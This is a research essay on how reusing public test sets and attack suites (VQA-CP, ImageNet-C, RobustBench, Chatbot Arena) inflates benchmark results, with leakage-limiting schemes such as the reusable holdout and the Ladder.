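An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so designers learn nothing new from being told what kind of examples it contains. A held-out attack suite is useful only as long as designers don't prepare for its particular threats, and a brief hint can be enough for them to do so. Salman and colleagues' spam filter still missed one in five messages with look-alike letters after training on two other attacks. A designer who hears that the test includes look-alike letters can add a step that converts them to ordinary ones before filtering, without seeing an example of the attack or a test score. This might close most of the gap, but it wouldn't help against the next unfamiliar attack.

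If designers have a list of 30 known attack families, telling them which six are in the suite takes only about 19 bits of information. They could then prepare for just those six.

Choosing settings by test score also leaks more information about the test set when a family of attacks is withheld. In nearly half of Fregonara and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, tuning on the test set gained nothing, almost always because tuning on the validation data had already led to the same settings. Their validation and test images came from one pool. When a family is withheld, the settings that do best on the validation data may be wrong for that family, so the test scores give designers new information. The bias from tuning on the test set was usually small in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments and hardly changed the rankings, but none of those experiments withheld a kind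 of attack.

### A benchmark that designers learned to invert

The clearest demonstration comes from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. Many questions have a usual answer, such as "yes" for those that begin "Is there a", so a model can score well without looking at the picture. To prevent this, researchers built the VQA-CP benchmark by redividing an older dataset, VQA v2. They sorted questions into 65 types by their opening words, grouped them by type and answer, and assigned whole groups at random to training or test. An answer that is common for one type of question in training is therefore usually rare for that type in the test.

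Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three troubling practices in how researchers used the VQA-CP benchmark. Most methods relied on knowing how the benchmark was built, in particular that answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. Almost all teams chose their settings on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. To check that a method still worked on familiar data, they retrained it on VQA v2, where answers are more evenly balanced, so that score came from a different trained model than the VQA-CP score.

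Teney and colleagues then built methods that exploit these practices and have no practical use. One ignores the picture and draws an answer at random, with the training frequencies for that type of question inverted so that rarer answers are more likely. Another takes an ordinary trained model and rules out its top answer. A third is closer to published methods. During training, it also pairs questions with random pictures and penalises the model for giving the right answer to them, with an adjustable weight on the penalty. They held back 8,000 of the training questions to test performance on familiar data without retraining.

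| Method | Yes/no questions, test (%) | Number questions, test (%) | Other questions, test (%) | All questions, test (%) | All questions, held back from training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 64.7 |
| Best published method in the comparison | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 52.0 | not reported |
| Random answers, frequencies inverted | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
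| Ordinary model, favourite answer banned | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 30.9 |
| Random pictures, weight 5 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 |
| Random pictures, weight 12 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 54.2 |

Random guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. It got almost none of the other questions right, because they have too many possible answers for inverted guessing to work. A team could still use guessing for yes/no and number questions and a published method for the rest, since a simple classifier can identify which of the three kinds of answer a question needs with more than 99% accuracy.

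The last two rows show the effect of choosing settings on the test. A weight of 12 gives the best overall test score, 3.4 points above the best published method, but it scores 1.8 points lower than a weight of 5 on the other questions and 5.1 points lower on the held-back ones. Teams that tuned for the overall test score would have moved towards the worse model without noticing, and retraining on VQA v2 would have hidden most of the damage.

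VQA-CP contains no attacks and changes only one thing between training and test, so a varied attack suite would be harder to exploit this way. Teney and colleagues did not measure how much of each published gain came from inversion, though they attribute a large fraction of the gains to the yes/no and number questions. Their experiment still shows that a method can lead on a benchmark for unfamiliar data by relying on knowledge of how that data was made.

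### When tuning on a suite is progress

Researchers who tune on a varied suite can reply that they are making defences better. If a filter now catches look-alike letters because its designers studied a public suite, spammers have lost a working technique. Attackers still use old attacks, so a developer who ignored published ones would be negligent.

This argument holds when the claim is about the families in the suite. In the example of twenty variants, nine of the 9.2 points are real as long as attackers stick to those six families. It also holds, to a degree, when a change helps with threats that played no part in choosing it, or when the differences between variants are too large for luck to explain. Teney and colleagues found a modest case of this when they trained only on the other questions, where guessing fails, and tried nine weights for the random-picture method. All nine beat the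 ordinary model on the test, by up to 2.0 points, so the gain did not depend on a lucky choice of weight. However, all nine also lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points of accuracy on the held-back questions.

Fregonara and colleagues argue that test-set tuning may be fairly harmless if every team does it, because the rankings in their study barely changed, and they encourage researchers to report it openly. Their argument is reasonable for a benchmark of ordinary images, but it applies poorly to a suite with only six families. There, the ranking of twenty equally good defences would depend almost entirely on which families each one happened to suit, and it would change with a different six families. Once designers have tuned a defence on a suite, its score there shows how well it handles threats they knew about, and readers should treat that score as they would one on the training families.

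## How far reuse has distorted results

In the invented example of twenty equally good defences, choosing the best one on a six-family suite inflated its score by about nine points. The best-known measurements of test-set reuse, which come from ordinary image tests without attacks, found much less distortion. Anyone who thinks reused attack suites are still sound can cite these measurements as a precedent.

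The argument that rankings on reused attack suites are probably sound relies on a comparison with image classification. Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, yet new test sets from the same sources ranked the models in nearly the same order, partly because competing models make mostly the same mistakes and a test with many classes is hard to overfit. Researchers have reused attack suites in much the same way.

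For this to work with attack suites as well, evaluators must be able to draw a second test from the same source, competing defences must be similar, there must be many possible answers, and designers must gain nothing from knowing what kinds of items the test contains.

### Rebuilding two image tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images), two benchmarks that researchers had by then used for almost ten years. They took images from the original sources, a large collection of small pictures for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet, and repeated the original labelling procedure. An earlier paper, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had reported accuracy drops of 4 to 10 points.

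A model can do worse on the new images for three reasons:

drop in accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the part of the old score that comes from tuning on the old test images. The distribution gap is the drop in score that occurs if the new images are harder than the old ones. Sampling error is chance variation in which new images were drawn, about a point either way for sets of this size.

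Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (no deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
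| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |

One model's drop can't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, but a series of models can. Later models come after more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, they should lose more. They lost less. Straight lines fit the results well:

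CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old ImageNet test therefore brought slightly more than a point on the new one.

Some of the apparent advantage of newer models comes from the scale, since a model near 100% accuracy has few points to lose. Recht and colleagues also converted the accuracies to positions on a normal curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2, which gave a better fit. On that scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in their summary table each lose between 0.42 and 0.48, and the weakest and the strongest both lose about 0.45. A test that was harder by the same amount for every model would produce this pattern.

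They also showed how easily such a difference in difficulty arises. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from one pool of correctly labelled Flickr photos. The versions differed in how many crowd workers had agreed that a photo showed the object. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third.

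The results don't rule out that reuse inflated all the scores without changing the ranking, which would happen if tuning raised every model's score on the original test set by roughly the same amount. Ruling that out would require a test set drawn at random from the same pool as the original and kept hidden for years, and Recht and colleagues knew of no such set for either benchmark.

### Similar mistakes and many classes

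*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* proposes that the old tests stayed useful despite reuse partly because models make similar mistakes. It compares 66 of the ImageNet models in pairs and counts how often both are right or both are wrong about the same image. The pairs agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes were independent. Models found by an automated search on CIFAR-10, in which each step depended on earlier results, agreed on about 97.5%, above the roughly 94% that their accuracy alone would imply.

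When models get the same images right and wrong, chance creates smaller differences between their scores, so choosing the highest scorer is less misleading. With 50,000 test images and models that are all 75.6% accurate, a standard calculation shows that researchers can test 257,397 models and still have a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the truth. Accounting for the models' similarity raises that number about fourfold. These figures apply only if researchers fix all the models before seeing any test scores. The paper also gives a bound for researchers who choose new models in response to earlier scores, but it improves on the usual bound only if the models they might try are similar enough.

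*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) examines how much someone could deliberately inflate their accuracy on a test set by submitting answers and seeing only the accuracy of each submission. In the worst case, the number of submissions needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

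They tried this on ImageNet, starting from a network with 75.1% accuracy and making 5,200 submissions. A simple version that used the network's confidence gained 0.42 points. Working only on the 10,000 images with the lowest confidence raised the gain to 1.44 points. When they also restricted each answer to the two classes the network ranked highest, they gained 3.0 points. Even that is a modest gain for so many submissions, and a researcher who meant no harm would be unlikely to find the method by accident.

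### Whether this carries over to attack suites

Evaluators can't draw a second attack suite from the same source, because people chose the attack families rather than sampling them. They can, however, keep the attack and test on different images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which describes a public leaderboard for attack-resistant image classifiers, did this with several image collections, including the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set. Models with higher robust accuracy on the original images also tended to have higher robust accuracy on the other collections.

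That is reassuring about the images, but every model was still tested on the attacks from the original test. In the example of twenty variants, using new items within each family removed almost none of the bias.

Competing defences may well be similar. Croce and colleagues note that the best entries for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits were all variants of one form of adversarial training. But defences that perform alike on familiar inputs may still differ on a withheld family. ModernBERT's ten training runs performed almost identically on known web attacks but very differently on path traversal. A fourfold increase in the number of models a suite can safely compare also helps less when the suite has six families, because the starting number is very small.

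Feldman and colleagues find that a test is easiest to game when it has only two classes. Image suites keep some of the protection that many classes give, because a classifier under attack still has to choose among them. A prompt filter or an intrusion detector usually has only two possible answers, and in a suite that holds only attacks, the correct answer is always "attack". Having many classes also protects only against guessing the labels, and a designer can prepare a classifier for fog without guessing any.

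The last premise fails most clearly, because designers can prepare for threats, such as look-alike letters, that they know are in a suite. The best direct evidence on how much this preparation matters comes from research on damaged images.

### Training images that resembled the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied ordinary image distortions such as noise, blur and fog, called corruptions. The standard benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, apply 15 corruptions at five strengths each. Developers often improve their scores by augmentation, or randomly altering the training images. To keep the test fair, they leave out the 15 test corruptions when altering these images.

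A small experiment suggested that this rule is too weak. Mintun and colleagues trained several models, each on one kind of alteration other than blur, and tested them on images with motion blur. The models trained on geometric changes, such as shifting the picture, did much better than a model trained on unaltered images, but colour changes did not help. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid copies of a shifted picture look blurred.

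To measure this kind of resemblance, they described each alteration or corruption t by its average effect on the internal features of a trained network, f(t). The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is then

distance = minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

where c runs over random instances of the corruption. They used the closest sample rather than the average because a model needs only a few relevant examples. When they mixed one test corruption, impulse noise, into the training images, the error on that corruption stayed low until its share was almost zero.

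Nine basic alterations can form 512 combinations. Mintun and colleagues trained a model on each combination, then compared the combination's distance from each corruption with the model's error on that corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, where 1 would mean that the closest combinations always had the lowest errors. Brightness was one of the exceptions. Published methods followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, was close to the noise corruptions and to "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels.

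They then built a new benchmark to see what happens without that resemblance. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C, with strengths set so that the new test would be about as hard as the old one for a model with ordinary training. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any published method performed.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on new corruptions (%) | Gain over ordinary training, ImageNet-C (points) | Gain over ordinary training, new corruptions (points) |
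|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method still beat ordinary training, but every method lost part of its lead. On ImageNet-C, nobody could have separated Patch Gaussian from AugMix. On the new corruptions they were 4.2 points apart, and Patch Gaussian fell to last place among the seven methods. (The last three rows come from models that other teams had trained with different settings, so their gains over ordinary training are less exact.)

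The smaller CIFAR-10 version showed the same pattern. With ordinary training, the error was 27.0% on the old corruptions and 27.1% on the new ones. The error rose from 17.0% to 23.8% with Patch Gaussian, from 11.1% to 16.0% with AugMix and from 19.4% to 21.0% with AutoAugment.

Recht and colleagues looked for diminishing returns on a new test as a sign of overfitting and did not find them. Their method gives a different result here. A straight line through the eight rows of the table has a slope of about 0.54, so a point gained on ImageNet-C brought roughly half a point on the new corruptions. For five other robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation, the slope is about 0.93, and three of the five did better on the new corruptions than on the old, so the new benchmark is not simply harder. Eight models and five models are few for fitting lines.

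The experiment doesn't show that reuse of ImageNet-C caused the loss. The designers may have kept techniques because they scored well on it, or their techniques may have resembled some of the 15 corruptions. AutoAugment, which its creators had tuned for accuracy on ordinary images, lost only 0.7 points, but this is weak evidence of reuse because it had gained little to begin with. It kept about 65% of that gain, close to the 60% that AugMix kept.

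The size of the loss also depends on how Mintun and colleagues chose the corruptions. They wanted dissimilar ones, so the loss would probably have been smaller with a random ten of the 30. Individual corruptions mattered a great deal too. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training.

These distortions are random, whereas an attacker would search for the version of each that fools the model. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate losses on an attack suite. The same mechanism probably applies to attacks, though, because a training attack can resemble a test attack just as a shifted picture resembles a blurred one.

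Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions as data, with one set for tuning and a dissimilar set for the final test. They point out that ImageNet-C has only 15 corruption types, a tiny dataset by the usual standards. The extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C for validation don't solve this because they resemble the test corruptions.

### Attacks that stayed "unseen" after publication

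*Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021) reused five of the ImageNet-UA attacks from 2019 (elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise) as unseen attacks, with the distortion limits that Kang and colleagues had calibrated. It added other attacks that earlier work had often used for the same purpose, so all the attacks on its list were already public.

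Their defence trains against an attack that looks for the change δ that maximises

loss(f(x + δ), y) − λ‖δ‖₂,

so the attacker pays a price for larger changes instead of facing a fixed limit. On CIFAR-10, the defence averaged 55.4% robust accuracy on seven unseen attacks, 5.9 points ahead of the best rival. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, it averaged 40.5% on eight, a lead of 3.2 points.

The model had not trained on these attacks, but its designers knew about them, so the attacks no longer met Kang and colleagues' definition of unforeseen. Azizmalayeri and Rohban knew from earlier work with the suite that training against the JPEG attack helps against other attacks, so they included a JPEG-trained model in their ImageNet comparison. JPEG therefore counts as a training attack in their ImageNet average but as an unseen attack in their CIFAR-10 average.

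The JPEG attack is also similar to the ℓ2 attack. On CIFAR-10, a model with ordinary ℓ2 training resisted the JPEG attack 60.1% of the time, against 38.6% for a model with ℓ∞ training. The new defence, whose training attack also limits ℓ2 size, scored 61.4%, while its closest rival scored 48.2%. Without the JPEG attack, the new defence's lead on CIFAR-10 would shrink from 5.9 to 4.7 points, so most of the lead does not depend on the similarity between the JPEG and ℓ2 attacks.

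On ImageNet, the new defence's lead over its closest rival was smaller on the reused suite than elsewhere. It averaged 1.7 points against the four ImageNet-UA attacks that counted as unseen and 4.6 points against the four from outside the suite. Most of the larger lead came from random noise and blur, which no attacker optimises. If the designers had tuned their defence to the 2019 attacks, the opposite pattern would be more likely. They also set the strength of each method's training attack by accuracy on unaltered images, which does not require looking at the unseen attacks.

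They report that their results improved when they replaced a measure of perceived difference between images with the simpler ℓ2 norm. If they saw that improvement on the unseen attacks, those attacks helped to choose the method. Such a choice might improve one paper's results very little. The concern is that these gains add up over many papers, which a single paper can't show.

### A fixed attack and the worry about adapting to it

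Croce and colleagues worried from the start that a designer could build a model on which their leaderboard's attack fails while a different attack would succeed. The leaderboard scores models with AutoAttack, which runs four attack procedures in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn into errors. Three of them use the model's gradients, which show how to change an image to increase the error, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs. AutoAttack searches for new altered images for every model, but it always uses the same search procedure, which a designer could exploit.

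To make that harder, the leaderboard excludes three kinds of model that tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust, such as models that give random answers. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to design attacks for each listed model, and they publish the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found next to the AutoAttack score. AutoAttack raises a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, because this suggests that the gradients were misleading.

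One model's designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one reduced this to 7.4%. A fixed attack can therefore substantially overestimate a defence's robustness. This case isn't evidence that the defence was adapted to AutoAttack, though, because its AutoAttack score was already far below the one its designers reported.

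The three highest CIFAR-10 entries in the paper look sound by comparison, because adding another standard attack lowered their robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. This is a weak check, however, and an attack designed against one of these models might have lowered its accuracy further.

Reusing the same defences can also distort the results of attacks. Attack researchers had long tested new methods on the same two public defences, and Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks overfit to them. On one of these defences, the best attack beat the second best by only 0.03 points. Croce and colleagues' collection of more than 80 models gives attack designers a broader test.

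Neither this evidence nor the more recent studies discussed earlier show whether defences adapted to AutoAttack after the leaderboard opened. The closest evidence is Young's comparison of prompt filters on public and new prompts, but the new prompts also differed in style.

### An experiment that would measure it

None of the studies discussed so far contains a controlled measurement of how much reuse has contaminated an attack suite. Recht and colleagues compared old and new images on only one kind of task, Mintun and colleagues deliberately chose new corruptions that differed from the old ones, and the ImageNet-UA results have no matching set of unpublished attack families for comparison.

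A proper measurement could use the hidden random half that Recht and colleagues wished for, with attack families in place of images. The organisers would collect, say, 24 families and assign 12 at random to a public suite and 12 to a secret one. Before publishing anything, they would test a group of existing defences on all 24. They would then release the public half and, over the next few years, test every new defence on both halves. For the average scores,

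contamination = (public − secret) for new defences − (public − secret) for the earlier defences.

General progress raises scores on both halves and cancels out. If the public half is easier, earlier defences also score higher on it, so the subtraction removes most of that difference. The remainder is improvement specific to the attack families that designers could study.

The organisers could also separate the effect of knowing the threats from the effect of seeing scores. They could give some teams only the names of the public families, and let others also submit defences and see their scores. If both groups improved equally on the public half, most of the improvement would come from knowing the threats, and limiting the number of submissions would help little.

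Such a study would need many defences. If a defence's score varies by 12 points from family to family, as in the earlier example, chance would move the gap between its scores on the two halves by about 5 points. Averaging over twenty unrelated defences would reduce that to about 1 point, but defences with the same design tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, so twenty real ones would give a less precise answer.

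## Restricting what a suite reveals

Organisers who want to reuse a suite can hide its attacks and limit what each test result reveals about them. Computer scientists have designed several such schemes for competitions and scientific datasets, and proved how long a test set stays trustworthy under them. Test sets in those settings hold many independent examples from one source, so they are very different from a suite with a handful of attack families.

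### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe the best-known scheme, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Analysts may do whatever they like with the training data, but they can reach the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. When an analyst wants to check the accuracy of a new model, the program works as follows:

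1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T, it returns the training accuracy. The program adds random noise to the threshold.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy plus some random noise, and takes one unit from a budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If a model does about as well on the holdout set as in training, the analyst learns only that the two scores are close. Noise added to the answers stops the analyst from pinning down the holdout accuracy by submitting slightly different models until the answer changes. The noise also keeps any single holdout example from having much effect on the answers, a property called differential privacy, so the analyst can't use the answers to fit the holdout examples.

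Let m be the number of questions, τ the error the analyst will tolerate and β the acceptable chance of failure. The guarantee assumes that the holdout examples are independent draws from one population. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is then within τ of the true value until the analyst has asked about B models whose training accuracy is wrong by more than τ/2. This takes a holdout set of the order of

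(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))) examples.

Because m appears only inside logarithms, an analyst can ask very many questions, but each one that reveals overfitting uses up budget. The constants in the proof are also so large that 100 questions, with a budget of ten, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, require about 55 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use and chose much looser settings for their own experiment.

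That experiment used 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, took the 500 strongest and combined them by majority vote to predict the label. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier appeared more than 63% accurate on both sets. With Thresholdout and a threshold of four points, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy. In a second version, 20 attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

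### The Ladder

A leaderboard can reveal less because it only has to show the best result so far. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a rule for machine-learning competition sites such as Kaggle. The leaderboard shows a new error rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, only if it beats the team's previous best by a margin η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If η is two percentage points, a team whose best filter misses 22% of attacks will still see 22% after submitting one that misses 21%, but will see 18% after submitting one that misses 17.7%.

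Blum and Hardt describe a way to climb an ordinary leaderboard without looking at the data. A team submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that happened to score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. On a test with n examples, k submissions can raise the score by an amount that grows like √(k/n). The Ladder limits the error to an amount that grows like (log k / n)^(1/3), whatever the team submits. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions increases the possible gain on the ordinary leaderboard tenfold, but raises the Ladder's limit by only about a quarter.

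Organisers may find it hard to pick a margin in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin itself. It compares two submissions example by example, calculates the standard deviation s of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n. They ran it on 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. Teams had not overfitted much in that competition, so the trial shows that the Ladder does little harm but not how much it helps.

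The Ladder doesn't remove all the luck from published scores. In the earlier example, a team tested twenty equally good filters on 200 prompts and published the best score, about 76% when the true rate was 70%. The self-adjusting margin would be about 4.6 points in that case. By a rough calculation, the leaderboard would end up showing between 74 and 75%, because the first submission needs no margin and a very lucky later one can still clear it.

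Blum and Hardt suggest one Ladder per team, which works only if nobody holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams that read each other's results and copy each other's designs are much like one team with many accounts. For this case, Blum and Hardt suggest a more conservative version with one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard.

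### Pass or fail

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, reduce the answer to a single bit. Researchers explore one part of their data freely and submit each hypothesis for a check against the other part. They learn only whether it passed, and they stop after a small number of passes. If p is the chance that a false hypothesis passes a single check, s the number of hypotheses and k the number of passes allowed, then

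chance of accepting any false hypothesis ≤ sᵏ × p.

Researchers who are told only that a hypothesis failed learn almost nothing, because they could have assumed the failure in advance, so a hundred failures do little to weaken the suite as a test. If they submit up to 100 hypotheses and stop at the first pass, a threshold of p = 0.0005 for each keeps the total risk of a false pass at 5%. If they continue to a second pass, the threshold has to be a hundred times smaller.

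Nakkiran and Błasiok say the technique isn't new, since Dwork and colleagues had already described a similar one. They argue that scientists who want to avoid false discoveries don't need to know how well a hypothesis did. Thresholdout releases a noisy score whenever a hypothesis overfits, so a researcher with many bad ideas soon uses up the budget. Nakkiran and Błasiok also suggest that journals could withhold part of a shared dataset and use it to check each paper that has passed review.

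### Counting families instead of examples

All these guarantees improve with n, the number of independent examples from one population. For a forecast about new families, n is the number of families, not the number of attacks.

Six or twenty families are too few even before anyone reuses the suite. For one defence, fixed in advance, a standard inequality that Blum and Hardt also use gives a 95% margin of

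√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)).

The margin is 55 percentage points with six families and 30 with twenty. Reducing it to five points would take about 740 families. The inequality allows for the worst possible spread between families, so the real uncertainty may well be smaller. But it also assumes that families are drawn at random, and attack families are hand-picked.

Organisers could ignore this and run the Ladder on the attacks themselves. In the example with twenty equally robust variants and six families, choosing the highest-scoring one inflated its score by 9.2 points. With 6,000 attacks as the examples, the Ladder's margin would be about 0.9 points, while the choice of families shifts each variant's average by about five points. Most chance improvements would therefore exceed the margin, and nearly all of the bias would remain. Treating the six families as the examples would raise the margin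 to about seven points, but would reduce the bias only to roughly seven points.

A more basic problem with Thresholdout is that it treats any gap between training and holdout scores as overfitting, but a gap is normal when an attack family is withheld. In the web-attack study by Kisielewicz and colleagues, ModernBERT caught 98 to 99% of the known families in all ten runs and 50 to 81% of the withheld one. With a threshold of four points, Thresholdout would have used a unit of its budget on each run and returned a noisy version of the holdout score. The proof allows organisers to replace the training score with another estimate, but that estimate would have to predict results on the withheld families, which would leave little need for the suite.

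The pass-or-fail rule can work with families, but only for a limited number of submissions. If a defence must beat the current best on all six families to pass, one that is no better has an even chance of winning on each family and passes with probability 1/64, or about 1.6%. The risk of a false pass is just under 5% after three submissions and exceeds 5% after a fourth. With twenty families and a pass mark of 17 wins, organisers could accept 38 submissions while keeping that risk below 5%, if the families were independent draws.

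The schemes do limit fitting to the particular attacks in a suite, but in the example such fitting accounts for only about 0.2 of the 9.2 points.

These restrictions don't help once the attacks are public. Kaggle can publish its test examples because it withholds the labels, but a suite of jailbreaks has no labels worth hiding. A team that has the prompts can compute its exact score on its own as often as it likes. Organisers therefore have to keep the attacks secret, and preferably the list of families too.

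### Private suites and submission caps

Few organisers implement any of the formal schemes. More commonly, they keep the test private, limit submissions and publish rounded scores. Kaggle limits how often teams may submit and bases the final ranking on a part of the test set not used for the public leaderboard. When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which was too fine to have much effect. They calculate that, for a test with 4,000 examples, scores must be rounded to about 1.6 percentage points before rounding starts to matter.

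A cap on each team's submissions reduces selection bias. In the six-family example, a team that tries three variants overstates its best score by about 4.2 points, compared with 9.2 for a team that tries twenty. But the cap doesn't limit the number of teams, and readers look at the top of the table. If fifty teams each submit three equally good defences, the best of the 150 scores will be about 13 points too high.

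Private suites can also leak through test results. About twenty pass-or-fail answers could in principle reveal the 19 bits that identify six families on a list of 30. Real answers would be noisier, so a team would need many more. Separate scores for each family would reveal the families much faster, but users need those scores to see where a defence is weak.

Vendors who run their own models can see the test directly. Singh and colleagues point out that a company that serves its own model on Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt sent to that model. When they entered three variants instead of one, the share of the leaderboard's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also found that a model fine-tuned with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, against 23.5% for one trained without any. The leaderboard's operators object that ArenaHard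 has only 500 fixed items and an automatic judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. The objection matters less for a private attack suite, since the suite would also be fixed. An organiser who sends secret jailbreaks to a vendor's server has to trust the vendor not to keep them.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena should have restricted what competitors saw, but it let some of them see all their scores and showed the public only the ones that companies chose to release. Besides Meta's 27 private variants, Singh and colleagues identified 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43 if the separate leaderboard for models that can process images is included. According to the conference version of the paper, the provider with 27 variants then released one model, which appeared in second place.

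The researchers entered two identical copies of one model and two versions of a larger model that had performed about equally well in their own tests. The two versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The researchers recommend that the leaderboard publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many private variants each provider can test, for example to three at a time.

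The operators, Arena, replied that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, that this policy has been public since March 2024, and that the two identical copies scored within each other's margins of error. They also rejected the simulated gains from private testing. Their own simulation put the effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and they say that it disappears as new users vote. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on Singh and colleagues' simulation, adds that the simulation combined the effect of choosing a better model with the effect of choosing a lucky one, and that only the second biases the score.

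Arena has a point about the size of the effect. The revised paper's summary gives about 100 points for ten variants, while its detailed text gives about 50 points for twenty, and these can't both be right. The intervals around the two identical copies were about 21 points either way. If 27 equally good variants had scores that uncertain, the best score would be a little over 20 points too high, though more votes would reduce this error. That is much less than 50 or 100 points, but it is enough to change a ranking on a leaderboard where 17 points spanned four other models. Overlapping margins of error don't answer the complaint, since a provider that can withdraw its lower scores benefits from such chance differences.

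Arena's best argument is that new votes, which come from new users with new prompts, correct for lucky scores. This doesn't apply to a fixed attack suite, which has the same families every time. Arena also considers it good if testing helps providers find the model people prefer, a defence that The Decoder also reported from a statement the operators posted on X. Providers who tune to people's votes have the right target because Arena is trying to measure those votes, but designers who tune to six known attack families have the wrong one unless attackers use only those six.

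Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived, if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under the version of its policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any model that it first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But providers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is finished. The policy does not require anyone to publish how many variants they tried, so readers can't correct the scores for that number themselves.

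### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't find mistakes in a suite they can't see. Kisielewicz and colleagues found the same address in every attack of a public collection, and Fomin found the same instruction in two password-extraction datasets. If the collections had been secret, only their owners could have noticed these flaws, and a defence that exploited either one would have scored very well for reasons outsiders couldn't explain. Outsiders also couldn't check whether the automatic judge had graded the answers correctly, or whether two supposedly different families were really the same.

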